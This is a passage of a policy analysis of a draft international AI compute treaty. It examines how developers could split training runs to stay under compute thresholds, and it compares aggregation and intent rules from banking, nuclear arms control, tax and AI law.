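The definition covers clusters with *more than* 1,280 GB, so it excludes a cluster of 16 H100s, which has exactly that much. The amendment therefore affects configurations in the middle of the range but not those at either end. The $1.6 million configuration that reaches 10^24 FLOP, the draft's ceiling, still does not exceed the registration limit. Changing "more than" to "at least" would cover these sites, but a developer could then avoid registration by using 15 chips per site.

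Faster connections weaken the amendment further. At 300 megabits per second, Rahman's cheapest way to reach 10^25 FLOP uses 23 sites with 16 H100s each and costs $18.6 million. At 1 gigabit per second, it uses 16 sites of that size and costs $12.9 million. The new limit covers neither configuration, and both are cheaper than the 34-site one it does cover. The resulting models would be somewhat worse, equivalent to 4.5 × 10^24 and 5.7 × 10^24 FLOP of efficient training, compared with 6.4 × 10^24 for the 34-site configuration.

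MIRI's claim that the change "closes the distributed training loophole" is therefore too strong. Rahman expects only that it will make evasion expensive and complicated, and so easier to detect through chip tracking, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. The MIRI post relies on the same effect, arguing that an evader with "tens of thousands of nodes" could not keep every visiting technician quiet. That argument is weak at 10^24 FLOP, where the evader needs two sites.

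The wording of the amendment also needs repair in three places:

- Article II defines an H100-equivalent as a unit of computing speed, so "accelerator memory greater than 16 H100-equivalents" means nothing until a later sentence supplies the figure of 1,280 GB. The figure should be in the rule itself.
- Rahman argues that the limit spares rendering farms, because their graphics cards use a cheaper type of memory. But the treaty text has "accelerator memory", without restricting it to the high-bandwidth type. Read literally, it covers a film studio with 60 graphics cards of 24 GB each. Rahman also describes the burden as if registration began at 4,000 GB, when nine GH200s are enough to pass 1,280 GB.
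- Article V still describes covered clusters by computing capacity alone. A site with 50 A100s is above the limit in Article II and below it in Article V. Article V also describes the larger stockpiles as "greater than" 16 H100-equivalents and the exempt ones as "less than" 16, so a site with exactly 16, the size an evader would choose, fits neither description.

### Chips that move and clusters that break up

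Under Article V, states have 120 days to move covered clusters into declared facilities. Smaller stockpiles may stay where they are, provided their owners do not combine or network them into a covered cluster, use them for prohibited training, or have them "rotated among sites to defeat monitoring".

The ban on rotation applies to hardware. A developer can split a run in sequence by leaving the chips in place and moving the partly trained model from one site to the next, which Article V does not restrict.

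Article V also provides that states "do not disaggregate, conceal, or otherwise reassign chips" to escape coverage. This is the closest the draft comes to a clause against splitting hardware. It clearly applies to a state that moves half of the 32 chips in one room elsewhere to avoid registration, but much less clearly to someone who buys 16 chips for each of two offices from the start, because there was never a cluster to break up.

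The promise not to disaggregate also binds only "Parties", meaning states. In Article IV, each state promises not to conduct oversized training runs and to "not permit any entity within its jurisdiction" to do so. Article V has no matching promise to stop such entities from breaking up clusters. If a private company divided its cluster, its government could argue that it had done nothing itself and that no covered cluster remained for it to register. Adding the Article IV wording to Article V would fix this.

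A less conspicuous paragraph may be more useful because it applies without proof that a state intended to evade the rules. It forbids states from spreading their AI chips across so many sites that monitoring them all becomes "infeasible". The Coalition Technical Body, the agency that would run the agreement, can order states to consolidate their chips further. But the next paragraph allows small stockpiles to remain outside declared facilities, and the draft does not settle which paragraph prevails.

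### Successive runs

Article IV bans "any training run exceeding the Strict Threshold", which is 10^24 FLOP, and requires approval for runs above 10^22. Article II defines a training run as "any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters", wherever it takes place and whoever owns the chips. Thirty-four sites that keep merging their updates are therefore carrying out a single run. The draft counts operations performed, without adjusting for the inefficiency of a split run or the use of 8-bit numbers. It lists reinforcement learning as training but does not say whether the computing other sites use to generate the model's attempts at tasks counts towards the total.

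The definition also doesn't specify when a process ends. Suppose a developer trains a model with 9 × 10^23 FLOP, stops, and a month later continues from the saved parameters with another 9 × 10^23. The total of 1.8 × 10^24 is well over the ceiling. One could argue that this is a single run, because the definition includes "curriculum training", in which a model goes through planned stages. But the draft treats pre-training and post-training as separate runs with separate limits, so it plainly allows for one model to go through several runs.

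The draft handles large pieces like these fairly well. It defines post-training as any run "executed after a model's pre-training" and limits it to 10^23 FLOP, so a second piece that counts as post-training is far over the limit. If the developer replies that the second piece continued pre-training, they come close to admitting that the two pieces were one run.

The answer fails for smaller pieces. Ten rounds of post-training at 9 × 10^22 FLOP each would add 9 × 10^23 FLOP to the same model, with every round under its limit. Each round is above 10^22 FLOP, so the developer would have to declare it, and American and Chinese inspectors at the facility would have to approve it in writing. The inspectors would receive all the training code and data, so they could see that each round started from the result of the last, and they could refuse approval. But refusal would be at their discretion,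 because the draft has no rule requiring them to add the rounds together.

Even that safeguard does not apply below 10^22 FLOP, because Article IV permits such runs "without oversight or approval". Training one model through slightly more than a hundred of these runs would take it past 10^24 FLOP. This would take two years on 16 H100s, but about a week at a registered facility with 1,600. Inspectors might well notice, because Article VII has them continuously monitor how such a facility uses its chips. But their job is to prevent prohibited activities, and on a literal reading a hundred permitted runs are not prohibited, which seems to me the clearest gap in the draft.

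Two general provisions do little to fill this gap. Article I forbids the development of artificial superintelligence "by any means", but Article II defines that as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Anyone relying on Article I would have to show that a model trained with 2 × 10^24 FLOP was a step towards such a system. Article II also creates a presumption that unauthorised development is aimed at superintelligence, but only where the development is "in violation of the limits described in Article IV". Each piece of a split run respects those limits, so relying on the presumption would be circular.

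States could close the gap without a formal amendment. The Technical Body may propose changes to technical definitions, including the definition of a training run, and each change stands unless a member of the Executive Council (initially the United States and China) vetoes it.

### Research on decentralised training

Article VIII restricts research into distributed or decentralised training methods "that would enable ASI development outside of monitored facilities" (ASI is artificial superintelligence). It also restricts research into methods "specifically optimized to evade the computational thresholds in Article IV". The second phrase is the only wording in the four articles that mentions evading the compute thresholds, and it applies only to research. A developer who splits a training run using methods that are already public, such as DiLoCo and its successors, is not doing research.

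Article VIII of the proposed treaty on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book about superintelligence, is broader. It restricts all "distributed or decentralized training methods", as well as methods optimised for consumer hardware. This wording is easier to apply because nobody has to predict what a method would enable, but it also covers Google's work on linking its own data centres.

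The draft could also restrict low-communication training through its whitelist of techniques. The Technical Body maintains the whitelist, and runs above 10^22 FLOP may use only the techniques on it. Article II counts "parallelism strategies", the ways of dividing training among chips, as methods used to create frontier models, so the Technical Body could leave low-communication training off the list. That would bind developers who declare their runs and give inspectors a clear violation to look for in the code, but it would not help them find undeclared runs.

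Scher and colleagues considered splitting when they wrote the research rules. Article VIII forbids states from funding, hosting, teaching or otherwise assisting prohibited research. According to the commentary, this keeps each state responsible when the work is divided among countries, for example if a company in one country employs someone in a second to operate chips in a third. Article IV, which covers training, has no equivalent provision.

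### How other drafts compare

The website also has its own version of the training limits, in If Anyone Builds It's *Article IV*. It uses the same numbers, applies them to each run, and has no rule for adding runs together. Its approval rule is weaker, because a declared run may go ahead if the agency has not responded or asked for more time within 30 days. A developer who declared many small runs at once might get some through unexamined.

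A 2023 draft treaty for a global compute cap would ban the development, possession and use of AI *systems* above a threshold, which starts at 10^24 FLOP and is based on the compute required to develop the system. Because the limit applies to the system, it should count all the compute that went into it, however many training runs that took. A developer could argue that the compute "required" was less than the total used, since a more efficient method would have needed less. Even so, this short draft handles successive runs better than MIRI's much longer one.

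The treaty's wording on hardware is worse. States must report "large concentrations" of advanced chips, but the treaty gives no figure, and a set of small sites would hardly qualify. The treaty also defines FLOP as 32-bit operations. Developers now do most of their training with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, so one could argue that most of the computing doesn't count. MIRI's counting rule avoids that problem, and a new clause could combine it with a limit that applies to the system.

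Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, propose a framework but no treaty wording. They would build many of the limits into the hardware, with tamper-proof caps on FLOP, licences that chips need in order to run, and fixed sets of chips that cannot connect freely to others. They would add a chip registry and identity checks on buyers. They concede that some of these measures, particularly the hardware changes, are not ready for use. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, they also warn that restrictions on networking are "increasingly questionable", because large-scale training now needs about a hundredth of the bandwidth it once did.

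Apart from the memory limit, the work from 2026 offers suggestions rather than new treaty text. *The Closing Window* (2026) proposes starting with a memory limit for unmonitored clusters and, if that is not enough, reducing their permitted size, which would require more intrusive tracking. Internet providers could also look for suspicious traffic, or intelligence agencies could search for the clusters directly. Rahman rates traffic monitoring as very ineffective, and *The Closing Window* acknowledges that competent adversaries might defeat it. All of these measures are meant for small sites that train together, so none would stop a registered facility from dividing one large run into a hundred permitted ones.

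## Deciding which pieces of computing are added together

A treaty needs an aggregation rule to stop a registered facility from dividing one large training run into a hundred permitted ones. The rule defines which pieces of computing count together toward the threshold. Its drafter has to decide whose computing counts, over what period, within what distance or through what connection, and on which model and its descendants. Banking, tax and arms control law offer precedents for each of these choices, but most settle only one or two of them, and an evader can split a run in any way the rule doesn't cover.

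### One customer and one day

US rules that require banks to report large cash transactions also say when to add transactions together. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 1010.313 Aggregation*, a bank must treat several transactions as one if it knows that they are "by or on behalf of any person" and that they total more than $10,000 in cash in or cash out during one business day. All the bank's domestic branches count as one institution. A deposit made at night or over a weekend counts toward the next business day's total.

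The test depends on what the institution as a whole knows. FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crimes bureau, considered a customer who gave cash to two agents of one money-transfer company on the same day, to be wired to the same person. Neither agent knew about the other transaction, but the company knew about both. Even a rule about "one person" requires someone to decide who that person is. In guidance on businesses with a common owner, FinCEN (2012) described an earlier case of a man who had three incorporated businesses and paid the expenses of some from the account of another.

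A cloud company could apply a similar rule to its customers fairly cheaply, because its billing records already show who used how many chips and when. But the cash-reporting rule adds up transactions only within one institution and one day. A customer can deposit $9,000 at each of two banks, or $9,000 on Monday and $9,000 on Tuesday, without triggering a report. For cash, the separate offence of structuring covers people who split deposits deliberately to avoid a report.

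The Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering, uses a looser test. Its Recommendation 10 requires banks to identify occasional customers whose transactions exceed 15,000 dollars or euros, whether in one operation or in several that appear linked. It sets no time limit and doesn't define "linked". This can cover deposits split between Monday and Tuesday, but two banks may reasonably disagree about which deposits look linked. Such a disagreement matters much more when it decides whether a country has violated a treaty than when it decides whether a bank must check a customer's identity.

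A third financial rule groups payments by what they pay for. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 1010.330* (2013), a business that receives cash in instalments adds together those relating to "a single transaction (or two or more related transactions)". A dealer who receives three payments of $4,000 for one car has received $12,000, even if each payment came on a different day. The equivalent for AI training would be to add up the computing that went into one model.

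### How long the period has to be

A single day works for cash because a deposit takes minutes, while training takes weeks or months. If a rule counts computing over a fixed period, a developer with few enough chips can never reach the threshold within it. The number of chips needed is n = C/(sW), where C is the threshold in FLOP, s is the speed each chip achieves and W is the length of the period in seconds. For a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP and H100s that each achieve 10^15 FLOP/s, as in the draft agreement's own calculation, the results are:

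| Period | H100s needed to reach 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|
| 1 day | 11,600 |
| 30 days | 386 |
| 1 year | 32 |
| 2 years | 16 |

With a 30-day period, a developer with 300 H100s could perform 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP in a year, more than nine times the ceiling, without violating it in any single period. To match a registration limit of 16 chips, the period must be at least two years. It must also be rolling, because if the count restarted every January, a developer could perform 9 × 10^23 FLOP in December and the same amount the next month.

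A rule that adds together all the training one person or company does over a long period can cover developers that never train a large model. A company that trains forty unrelated models in two years, at 3 × 10^22 FLOP each, performs 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP in total, though none of the models is large. A regulator might want a report from that company, but a ban that covered it would be hard to defend.

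### Explosions five seconds and 40 kilometres apart

The clearest rule about time and distance comes from arms control. In the *Treaty on Underground Nuclear Explosions for Peaceful Purposes* (1976), the United States and the Soviet Union limited any single explosion outside their weapons test sites to 150 kilotons. The treaty counts several explosions as a "group explosion" if each follows the last by no more than five seconds and straight lines of no more than 40 kilometres each can connect all the firing points. A group may exceed 150 kilotons in total only if the other side can identify and measure each explosion in it, and no group may exceed 1,500 kilotons.

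If a state sets off two 100-kiloton charges 30 kilometres and four seconds apart, they form a group of 200 kilotons and the other side may send observers. With six seconds between them, they count as two explosions, each well within the limit. The definition also links charges through the ones between them. Five charges in a line, each 40 kilometres and five seconds from the next, form one group, although the first and last are 160 kilometres and 20 seconds apart.

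These figures reflect the limits of measuring equipment. In a briefing paper sent to American missions before the signing, the Department of State explained that instruments far from a group of explosions could not reliably separate them and measure each one. The negotiators weren't deciding when several blasts became one project, so a drafter who copied the 40 kilometres into a compute treaty would be using a figure chosen for a different purpose. Volunteers trained Covenant-72B over the internet, and the distance between them made no difference.

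In some low-communication training methods, each site exchanges updates with only a few others, so two sites can work on the same model without ever contacting each other. A rule that joins sites whenever they exchange parameters or updates, directly or through other sites, is useful here because it would count the computing at all of these sites together.

Setting a time limit between stages of training is riskier. An explosion is over in an instant, whereas a partly trained model can be saved as a file, called a checkpoint, and is just as usable six months later. If the clause counted stages together only when they were no more than 30 days apart, an evader would wait 31 days. Under a treaty that slows research, the delay would do the evader little harm.

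The 1976 treaty's rules for larger groups are also worth borrowing. Its original *Protocol to the Treaty on Underground Nuclear Explosions for Peaceful Purposes* required the state carrying out a group explosion with a planned total above 50 kilotons to report the number of charges, the location of each to within 100 metres, and the intervals between them to within a tenth of a second. Above 75 kilotons, the state also had to describe the geology. Above 100, the two sides could agree on observers, and above 150 the other side had a right to send them and to measure each explosion. Above 500, the observers could install a local network of seismometers, with up to five more stations than there were charges. A group of that size could include no more than five charges of 50 kilotons or less.

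According to the State Department paper, larger groups of explosions carried a greater risk that a state would hide an undeclared one among them, so inspectors had more powers for larger groups. A compute treaty could similarly allow training across several declared sites if inspectors can measure the work at each. It could also require more access for inspectors as the planned total compute rises, and limit the number of very small sites in a large project.

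### National totals and Iran's uranium

A treaty could also give each state one allowance for all computing within its borders. *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), the model for the International Atomic Energy Agency's (IAEA) inspection agreements under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, sets a national limit of this kind for nuclear material in paragraph 37. A state may ask the IAEA to exempt small amounts of material, but the total exempt in the whole country may never exceed one kilogram of plutonium and enriched uranium, adjusted for enrichment, or ten tonnes of natural uranium. Other materials have their own allowances. Dividing a stock among ten laboratories doesn't increase the amount that can be exempt, because the total includes material regardless of who owns it or where in the country it is.

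A safeguards protocol published by the UK government (2024) requires Britain to report any export of more than ten tonnes of less refined uranium to a state without nuclear weapons. Britain must also report successive exports to the same state that are each below ten tonnes but exceed ten tonnes in total.

A national limit on the total number of unregistered chips could not enforce a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP by itself unless it allowed only about 16 chips for an entire country, which no government with a technology industry would accept. A more realistic limit of, say, 1,600 chips would permit a hundred sites of the largest unregistered size, which together could in theory perform 10^24 FLOP in a week. That limit would still reduce how many small sites inspectors have to worry about, and it would make the draft agreement's vague ban on having too many sites to monitor more specific by setting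 a number.

A state can misuse a small-quantity rule, as Iran did with uranium it imported in 1991. In February 2003 Iran acknowledged that it had imported 1,800 kilograms of natural uranium compounds that year without reporting them. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT safeguards agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003), Iran said it had interpreted Articles 34(c) and 95 of its safeguards agreement to mean that it did not have to report the import, because the total did not exceed one "effective kilogram". This unit weights nuclear material by type and enrichment, and natural uranium counts at one ten-thousandth of its weight. The compounds contained about 1,330 kilograms of uranium, which Iran (2003) gave as 0.13 effective kilograms in a statement to the agency's board.

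The IAEA rejected this interpretation because Article 34(c) required Iran to report any quantity of material pure enough for making fuel or for enrichment. Iran had applied the one-kilogram threshold in Article 95 to this duty, but that threshold only determined which imports also required advance notice. Iran did not rely on the exemption in paragraph 37, although the 1,330 kilograms was well within the ten-tonne limit. A state has to request that exemption, which means disclosing the material.

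If a compute treaty has separate thresholds for registration, approval and prohibition, a government could argue that being below one exempts it from the others. Under the draft agreement, for example, it could claim that runs too small to need approval never count towards any threshold. The clause should state that being below one threshold does not remove duties attached to another. If the clause exempts small stocks of chips, the exemption should apply only once a state has requested it.

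### Related companies and split contracts

Tax law has dealt with businesses that divide their work among sister companies. A foreign company usually owes tax on its business profits in a country only if it has a "permanent establishment" there, and many tax treaties count a construction site as one only after twelve months. A builder could stay under that limit by working on a site for eleven months and then having a sister company finish the job in another eleven. Article 14 of the multilateral tax convention drafted at the OECD adds the two periods if the companies are closely related and their activities at the site are connected. It ignores any period of 30 days or less.

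Article 13 covers businesses divided by function. Tax treaties often exempt places used only for minor work, such as storing goods, so a company could split one business into parts that each look minor. The article removes the exemption if the same company or closely related ones carry out complementary functions of one cohesive business, and the combined activity is more than minor. Neither article requires proof that anyone meant to avoid tax, because the convention has a separate purpose test. States may opt out of both articles.

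Article 13 suggests a way to handle training that is divided by task, in which one company generates training text, a second pre-trains the model and a third does the reinforcement learning. Each part may look small, but together they produce one model. Article 14 suggests treating the model as the equivalent of the building site and adding up the work that related companies do on it.

Its 30-day minimum should not be carried over to a compute clause, because ignoring small stages would recreate the draft agreement's gap for runs below 10^22 FLOP. A minimum can reasonably determine which stages a developer must report immediately, as long as every stage counts towards the total.

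The tax rules also combine the work of different companies only if those companies are related, so they would not cover independent ones. Most participants in Covenant-72B, for example, may have had no connection apart from training the same model.

### Following the model

A rule based on lineage counts all the computing that went into a model's parameters, including those inherited from earlier models. California's SB 53 has a version of this rule, with a threshold of 10^26 operations that covers the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier model. A developer who trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and later adds 2 × 10^25 has a total of 1.1 × 10^26, which is over the threshold regardless of how much time passes between the stages.

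California's vetoed SB 1047 treated fine-tuning differently. According to Pistillo and colleagues, its final version had a separate category for models made by fine-tuning an already covered model using at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million. Because this category counted only the operations added by fine-tuning, a developer could fine-tune a model repeatedly with 2 × 10^25 operations each time and stay outside it.

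SB 53 refers to modifications that "the developer" makes, which leaves some doubt about whether modifications count when another company takes over the model and makes them. A treaty clause should cover modifications by anyone.

The European Commission addressed this problem in its 2025 guidelines for the AI Act. The guidelines treat a model's life as beginning with its large pre-training run, so whatever the provider does to it afterwards belongs to the same model. Another company that modifies the model takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. This rule spares the many small firms that fine-tune open models, and it makes sense for deciding who must file paperwork, but it would fail as a ceiling on total compute. If four unrelated companies in succession each added 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP to a model trained with 9 × 10^23, the total would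 reach 1.9 × 10^24, although no company would have added more than a third of the original compute.

The rule should also run in one direction, counting the computing used to train an AI model and its ancestors but not its siblings (other models built from the same ancestor). If ten laboratories each add 10^22 FLOP to an open model that took 5 × 10^23 FLOP to train, each resulting model has a total of 5.1 × 10^23 FLOP, and none contains the others' work. The chain in the 1976 treaty runs in both directions, so it would put all ten in one group with a total of 6 × 10^23 FLOP.

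Counting compute by lineage can be hard on whoever modifies a model last. A student who adds 2 × 10^22 FLOP to a model trained with 9.9 × 10^23 would exceed the ceiling, perhaps without knowing the original figure. Developers should therefore have to publish a running total with each model they release. Models from before the treaty need a separate rule. DeepSeek-V3, for example, took more than 3 × 10^24 FLOP, so any fine-tuning of it would exceed the ceiling. One solution is to count only the compute added after the treaty takes effect and cap the total across all rounds at 10^23 FLOP, the draft agreement's post-training limit.

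### Checkpoints, merged models, synthetic data and distillation

Erben and colleagues offer the most detailed proposal for deciding what belongs in a model's compute total. They count a computation if it directly updates the final model's parameters, or if it creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state. Under this test, failed experiments and data cleaning do not count.

Checkpoints are the easiest case. Each checkpoint's total includes all the training before it, so the rule adds only the computing done since the last checkpoint. Moving the file to another site, company or country doesn't change the total.

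When a developer merges models by averaging their parameters, Erben and colleagues count the compute for any shared ancestor once, then add the compute used separately on each model. Suppose a base model took 5 × 10^23 FLOP to train, two teams each used another 2 × 10^23 to train their own copy, and a developer merged the copies. The total is 9 × 10^23. Adding the totals of the two copies would give 1.4 × 10^24, because it would count the base twice.

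However, they recommend counting only the largest component when a developer builds a "mixture of experts", a model made of several specialised parts, from existing models. Ten models trained with 10^25 FLOP each would then count as 10^25 FLOP together instead of 10^26. They recognise that developers could use this rule to hide computing, but prefer it for simplicity until there is evidence of abuse.

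The largest-component rule is defensible in a law that imposes safety duties, but it is a poor fit for a ban that some developers will try to evade. If it extended to the copies that DiLoCo sites merge, a run split evenly among 34 sites would count as one thirty-fourth of its true size. A treaty should add the components together. This would discourage a useful technique, because merged models gain less capability than their combined computing suggests, as Erben and colleagues point out. That drawback seems acceptable, since developers could still merge small models freely.

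It is harder to decide whether to count the computing used to generate synthetic data, meaning training data that another AI model generated. Erben and colleagues leave it out if other developers could reuse the data. They acknowledge that this fits badly with recital 111 of the AI Act, which lists synthetic data generation among the activities that improve a model's capabilities. They do count the computing used to generate data tied to the model in training, such as the games AlphaGo Zero played against itself to learn the board game Go. AlphaGo Zero used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to generate each move and about 10^11 FLOP to train on it, so leaving out the games would miss more than 99% of the computing.

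By the same reasoning, the computing used to generate a model's attempts at problems during reinforcement learning counts towards its total, even if hundreds of other machines generate them. But a developer could save those attempts, publish them and call them a reusable dataset. A stricter rule would count the computing used to generate any data made by or for the developer, and exclude only data that was publicly available before training began.

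The total for a distilled model depends heavily on these definitions. For example, when a 10-billion-parameter "student" model learns from a 70-billion-parameter "teacher" on 1 trillion tokens, training the student takes 6 × 10^22 FLOP. For every token, the teacher also supplies its probabilities for what comes next, which takes two operations per parameter. Over the whole run, this adds 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP, more than twice the student's training. Erben and colleagues would count both, for a total of 2 × 10^23. If the teacher instead wrote ordinary text for the student to read, they would probably treat it as reusable data and count only 6 × 10^22. If the rule also counted the teacher's training, at 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP for a model like LLaMA-2-70B, the 2 × 10^23 total would rise to 1.04 × 10^24, just over the draft agreement's ceiling.

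Counting the teacher's training goes too far, because it would make nearly every student of a large model illegal, however small the student. Any model trained on web pages that contain chatbot output would also have to count part of the training of several teachers. Counting only the computing used to run the teacher for a particular student is more practical, because it took place on identifiable chips. But the student may still gain much of the teacher's ability with a fraction of the computing. A separate limit on learning from models above the ceiling would address that more directly.

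Two details of the European proposal would also need tightening for a treaty. Erben and colleagues would let developers skip detailed tracking of operations that together make up less than 20% of the total. At a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, that is up to 2 × 10^23 FLOP, twice the draft agreement's allowance for post-training. They would also average the hardware-based and model-based estimates of the total, but the main text of their study uses the geometric mean and its annex uses the harmonic mean. For estimates of 8.5 × 10^23 and 1.19 × 10^24 FLOP, the geometric mean is just over the 10^24 ceiling and the harmonic mean is just under it.

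The table shows how each kind of rule would treat the four cases if a drafter adapted it to computing.

| Rule | Checkpoint passed to another site | Merged models | Synthetic data | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person, fixed period | Adds stages by the same person within the period | Adds models that person trained within the period | Counts only if the rule covers more than training | Adds the teacher only if the same person trained it within the period |
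| Linked operations | Adds the stages if the link is visible | Adds the models if the link is visible | Depends on judgement | Depends on judgement |
| Time and connection | Adds stages unless the gap is too long | Adds models merged within the time limit | Leaves it out unless sending data counts as a connection | Same as for synthetic data |
| National total of chips | Counts chips in the country, whatever they do | Same | Same | Same |
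| Related companies | Adds stages by related companies | Adds models from related companies | Adds it as a complementary function | Adds the teacher's work if a related company runs it |
| Lineage | Always adds the stages | Adds them, with a shared base counted once | Depends on the definition | Adds the teacher's work for the student if the definition includes it |

### Three rules and three totals

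A hypothetical treaty sets a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP and no separate limit for post-training. Two independent companies, North and South, train a model together from January to March, exchanging updates between their sites. North performs 4 × 10^23 FLOP and South 3 × 10^23. In February, North also trains an unrelated weather model using 2 × 10^23 FLOP. In July a third company, West, which operates in another country, takes the joint model's checkpoint and continues training it with another 5 × 10^23 FLOP.

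| Rule | What it adds | Highest total | Above the ceiling? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person over two years | North's share of the joint model and its weather model | 6 × 10^23 | No |
| Sites that exchange updates, with gaps of up to 30 days | North's and South's joint training | 7 × 10^23 | No |
| Lineage of the model | The joint training and West's continuation | 1.2 × 10^24 | Yes |

The rule based on one person counts the weather model, which contributed nothing to the larger model, and omits most of the training that did contribute. The second rule would also reach 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP if West had started in April, so a three-month delay is enough to evade it. If North had used another 10^23 FLOP in May to generate text for West's stage, the lineage total would be 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the treaty counted the computing used to generate synthetic data, and 1.2 × 10^24 if it didn't.

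Lineage is the best basis for a ban because it gives the same total however developers divide the work, but it is also the hardest to apply. A cloud company's records can show how much computing West bought and when, but not whether its model began as someone else's checkpoint, and West can claim to have started from scratch. A treaty therefore also needs cruder totals for each customer and country, with thresholds low enough to prompt questions about where a model came from. The answers would determine whether the ban applies.

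## Choosing what must be proved: result, knowledge or purpose

Inspectors who have added up the pieces of a training run still need to know what else, if anything, they must prove. In the last example, West took over a checkpoint from two other companies and trained it past the ceiling. A treaty could judge West in four ways:

- Under a result test, West has violated the treaty because the total is too high. What it knew or wanted makes no difference.
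- Under a knowledge test, West has violated it only if it knew how much computing had already gone into the checkpoint.
- Under a purpose test, West must have taken over the checkpoint in order to get around the ceiling.
- Under a rebuttable presumption, inspectors prove some outward facts, such as the total and a handover just below the limit. The treaty then treats West as an evader unless West shows otherwise.

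Knowledge can mean several things here. West might know the checkpoint's history but not the ceiling, or know both without realising that the treaty counts earlier training. American courts settled a very similar question about cash transactions.

### What US structuring law prohibits

Congress made structuring an offence in 1986, sixteen years after it required banks to report large cash transactions. Section 5324 of title 31 of the U.S. Code, *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*, bans splitting up a transaction "for the purpose of evading" that reporting duty. It also covers attempts, helping someone else, and causing a bank to file a false report or fail to file one. The purpose requirement applies to all of these acts.

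The section applies regardless of where the money came from. Someone who divides a lawful inheritance into small deposits to avoid a report commits the same offence as a drug dealer who does so. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or ten if the person is also breaking another law or the structuring is part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in a year. The source doesn't matter because the reports help investigators find crimes they don't yet know about. The Department of Justice (2018) defended the law to Congress on the ground that the reports are useful in criminal, tax and counter-terrorism work.

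The purpose test also lets the offence reach much further than the reporting rule. Structuring can involve any amount, at any number of banks, over any number of days. A treaty clause with a purpose test could cover a plan spread over five years and ten companies, and it would not need to set a time period or define a link between the companies. It could also apply before anyone has exceeded a limit, for example to a company that has bought 16 chips for each of 30 offices and has a written plan to link them. A result test would not yet cover that company. This is the best argument for having a purpose test somewhere in a treaty.

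### Ratzlaf and the meaning of "willfully"

The Supreme Court case *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994) arose from a $160,000 blackjack debt that Waldemar Ratzlaf owed a casino in Reno. A week after losing the money, he came back with $100,000 in cash. The casino told him that it had to report cash payments above $10,000 but could accept a cashier's cheque, and sent an employee with him to the local banks. When he learned that banks had to report cash too, he bought cheques for less than $10,000, each from a different bank.

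Ratzlaf admitted that he knew about the banks' duty and meant to avoid triggering it, but argued that the government also had to prove he knew structuring was illegal. The Supreme Court agreed by five votes to four. A separate section of the law punished only people "willfully violating" the rules, and the majority reasoned that "willfully" had to require something more than an intention to evade, which was already part of the offence.

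The majority also thought structuring could be fairly innocent, for example when a shopkeeper deposits $9,500 twice a week to reduce the risk of a tax audit, or when a person splits deposits for fear that a bank's report will attract burglars. In an 1873 case, the Court saw nothing wrong with paying $20 by two $10 cheques to avoid a stamp duty that began at $20. Justice Blackmun replied for the minority that anyone who splits up tens of thousands of dollars to avoid a report already knows the law regulates such payments. He thought the ruling would make most prosecutions difficult or impossible. The majority answered that juries could infer knowledge from conduct.

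Ten of the eleven federal appeals courts that had considered the question had taken the same view as Blackmun. The exception, according to an archived Department of Justice manual, was a 1993 decision that also accepted reckless disregard of a legal duty as enough. Congress sided with the ten courts in September 1994, eight months after the ruling, by giving section 5324 its own penalty provision without the word "willfully". Prosecutors must now show that a person split up transactions, knew about the bank's duty to report, and intended to evade it.

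A treaty that requires states to punish splitting should specify what the accused must have known. For a company, it would be sensible to require proof that it knew of, or recklessly disregarded, both the earlier training and the compute limit. Requiring proof that the company also knew splitting was illegal would reward companies that avoided legal advice.

### What happened when proof of purpose came last

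American authorities can also take structured money through civil forfeiture, which does not require a criminal conviction. A judge can issue a seizure warrant on probable cause. To keep the money, the government must then show that a violation more likely than not occurred.

The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, which audits the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), examined how this worked in practice. Its 2017 report, *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds*, covers fiscal years 2012 to 2014, when the IRS carried out 431 investigations that led to civil seizures mainly for structuring. The auditors drew a random sample of 306, dropped five that did not belong, and could not classify another 23. In 252 (91%) of the remaining 278, the money had a legal source, and 26 involved other illegal activity. Most of the 252 concerned ordinary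 businesses that handle cash, such as restaurants and petrol stations. IRS agents identified tax violations in 21 of these cases. In the other 231, the government kept $17.1 million.

Agents usually relied on the pattern of deposits to get the warrant. They interviewed the owner to establish knowledge and intent only after seizing the money, often on the same day and before the owner knew about the seizure. In 54 investigations the owner gave a realistic explanation, and in 43 of these TIGTA found no evidence that the agents had considered it. Only one owner in the 252 cases pursued hers to a judgment, and she won because the government had missed a filing deadline. The agencies involved also had a financial interest, since state and local forces received $24.6 million of the $57.5 million forfeited from seizures in fiscal years 2012 to 2015.

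The 91% figure covers cases where structuring was the main ground for the seizure, so it does not show that nine in ten people who structure have money from legal sources. "Legal source" also means only that the auditors found no evidence of an illegal one, and they thought many of the deposit patterns might point to tax avoidance. Even so, the law's purpose test, which applied throughout, protected very few of these owners because the seizure came before anyone examined their purpose.

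The head of IRS criminal investigation replied, in Accounting Today's *IRS seized funds from lawful activity when pursuing anti-structuring cases*, that his agents had never violated the law, which does not distinguish between legal and illegal sources of money. The IRS had already changed its policy in October 2014 and stopped seizing legally earned money for structuring alone, unless the circumstances were exceptional. Investigations with civil seizures fell from 171 in fiscal 2014 to 22 the next year.

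Money Laundering Watch (2017), a law blog, described a bill to put similar limits into law. Congress enacted a version in the Taxpayer First Act of 2019. The IRS may now seize money for structuring only if it came from an illegal source or if the owner structured it to conceal another crime. Owners can also ask for a prompt court hearing after a seizure. The Act did not change section 5324, so structuring money from a legal source is still a crime.

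### Sums just under the limit

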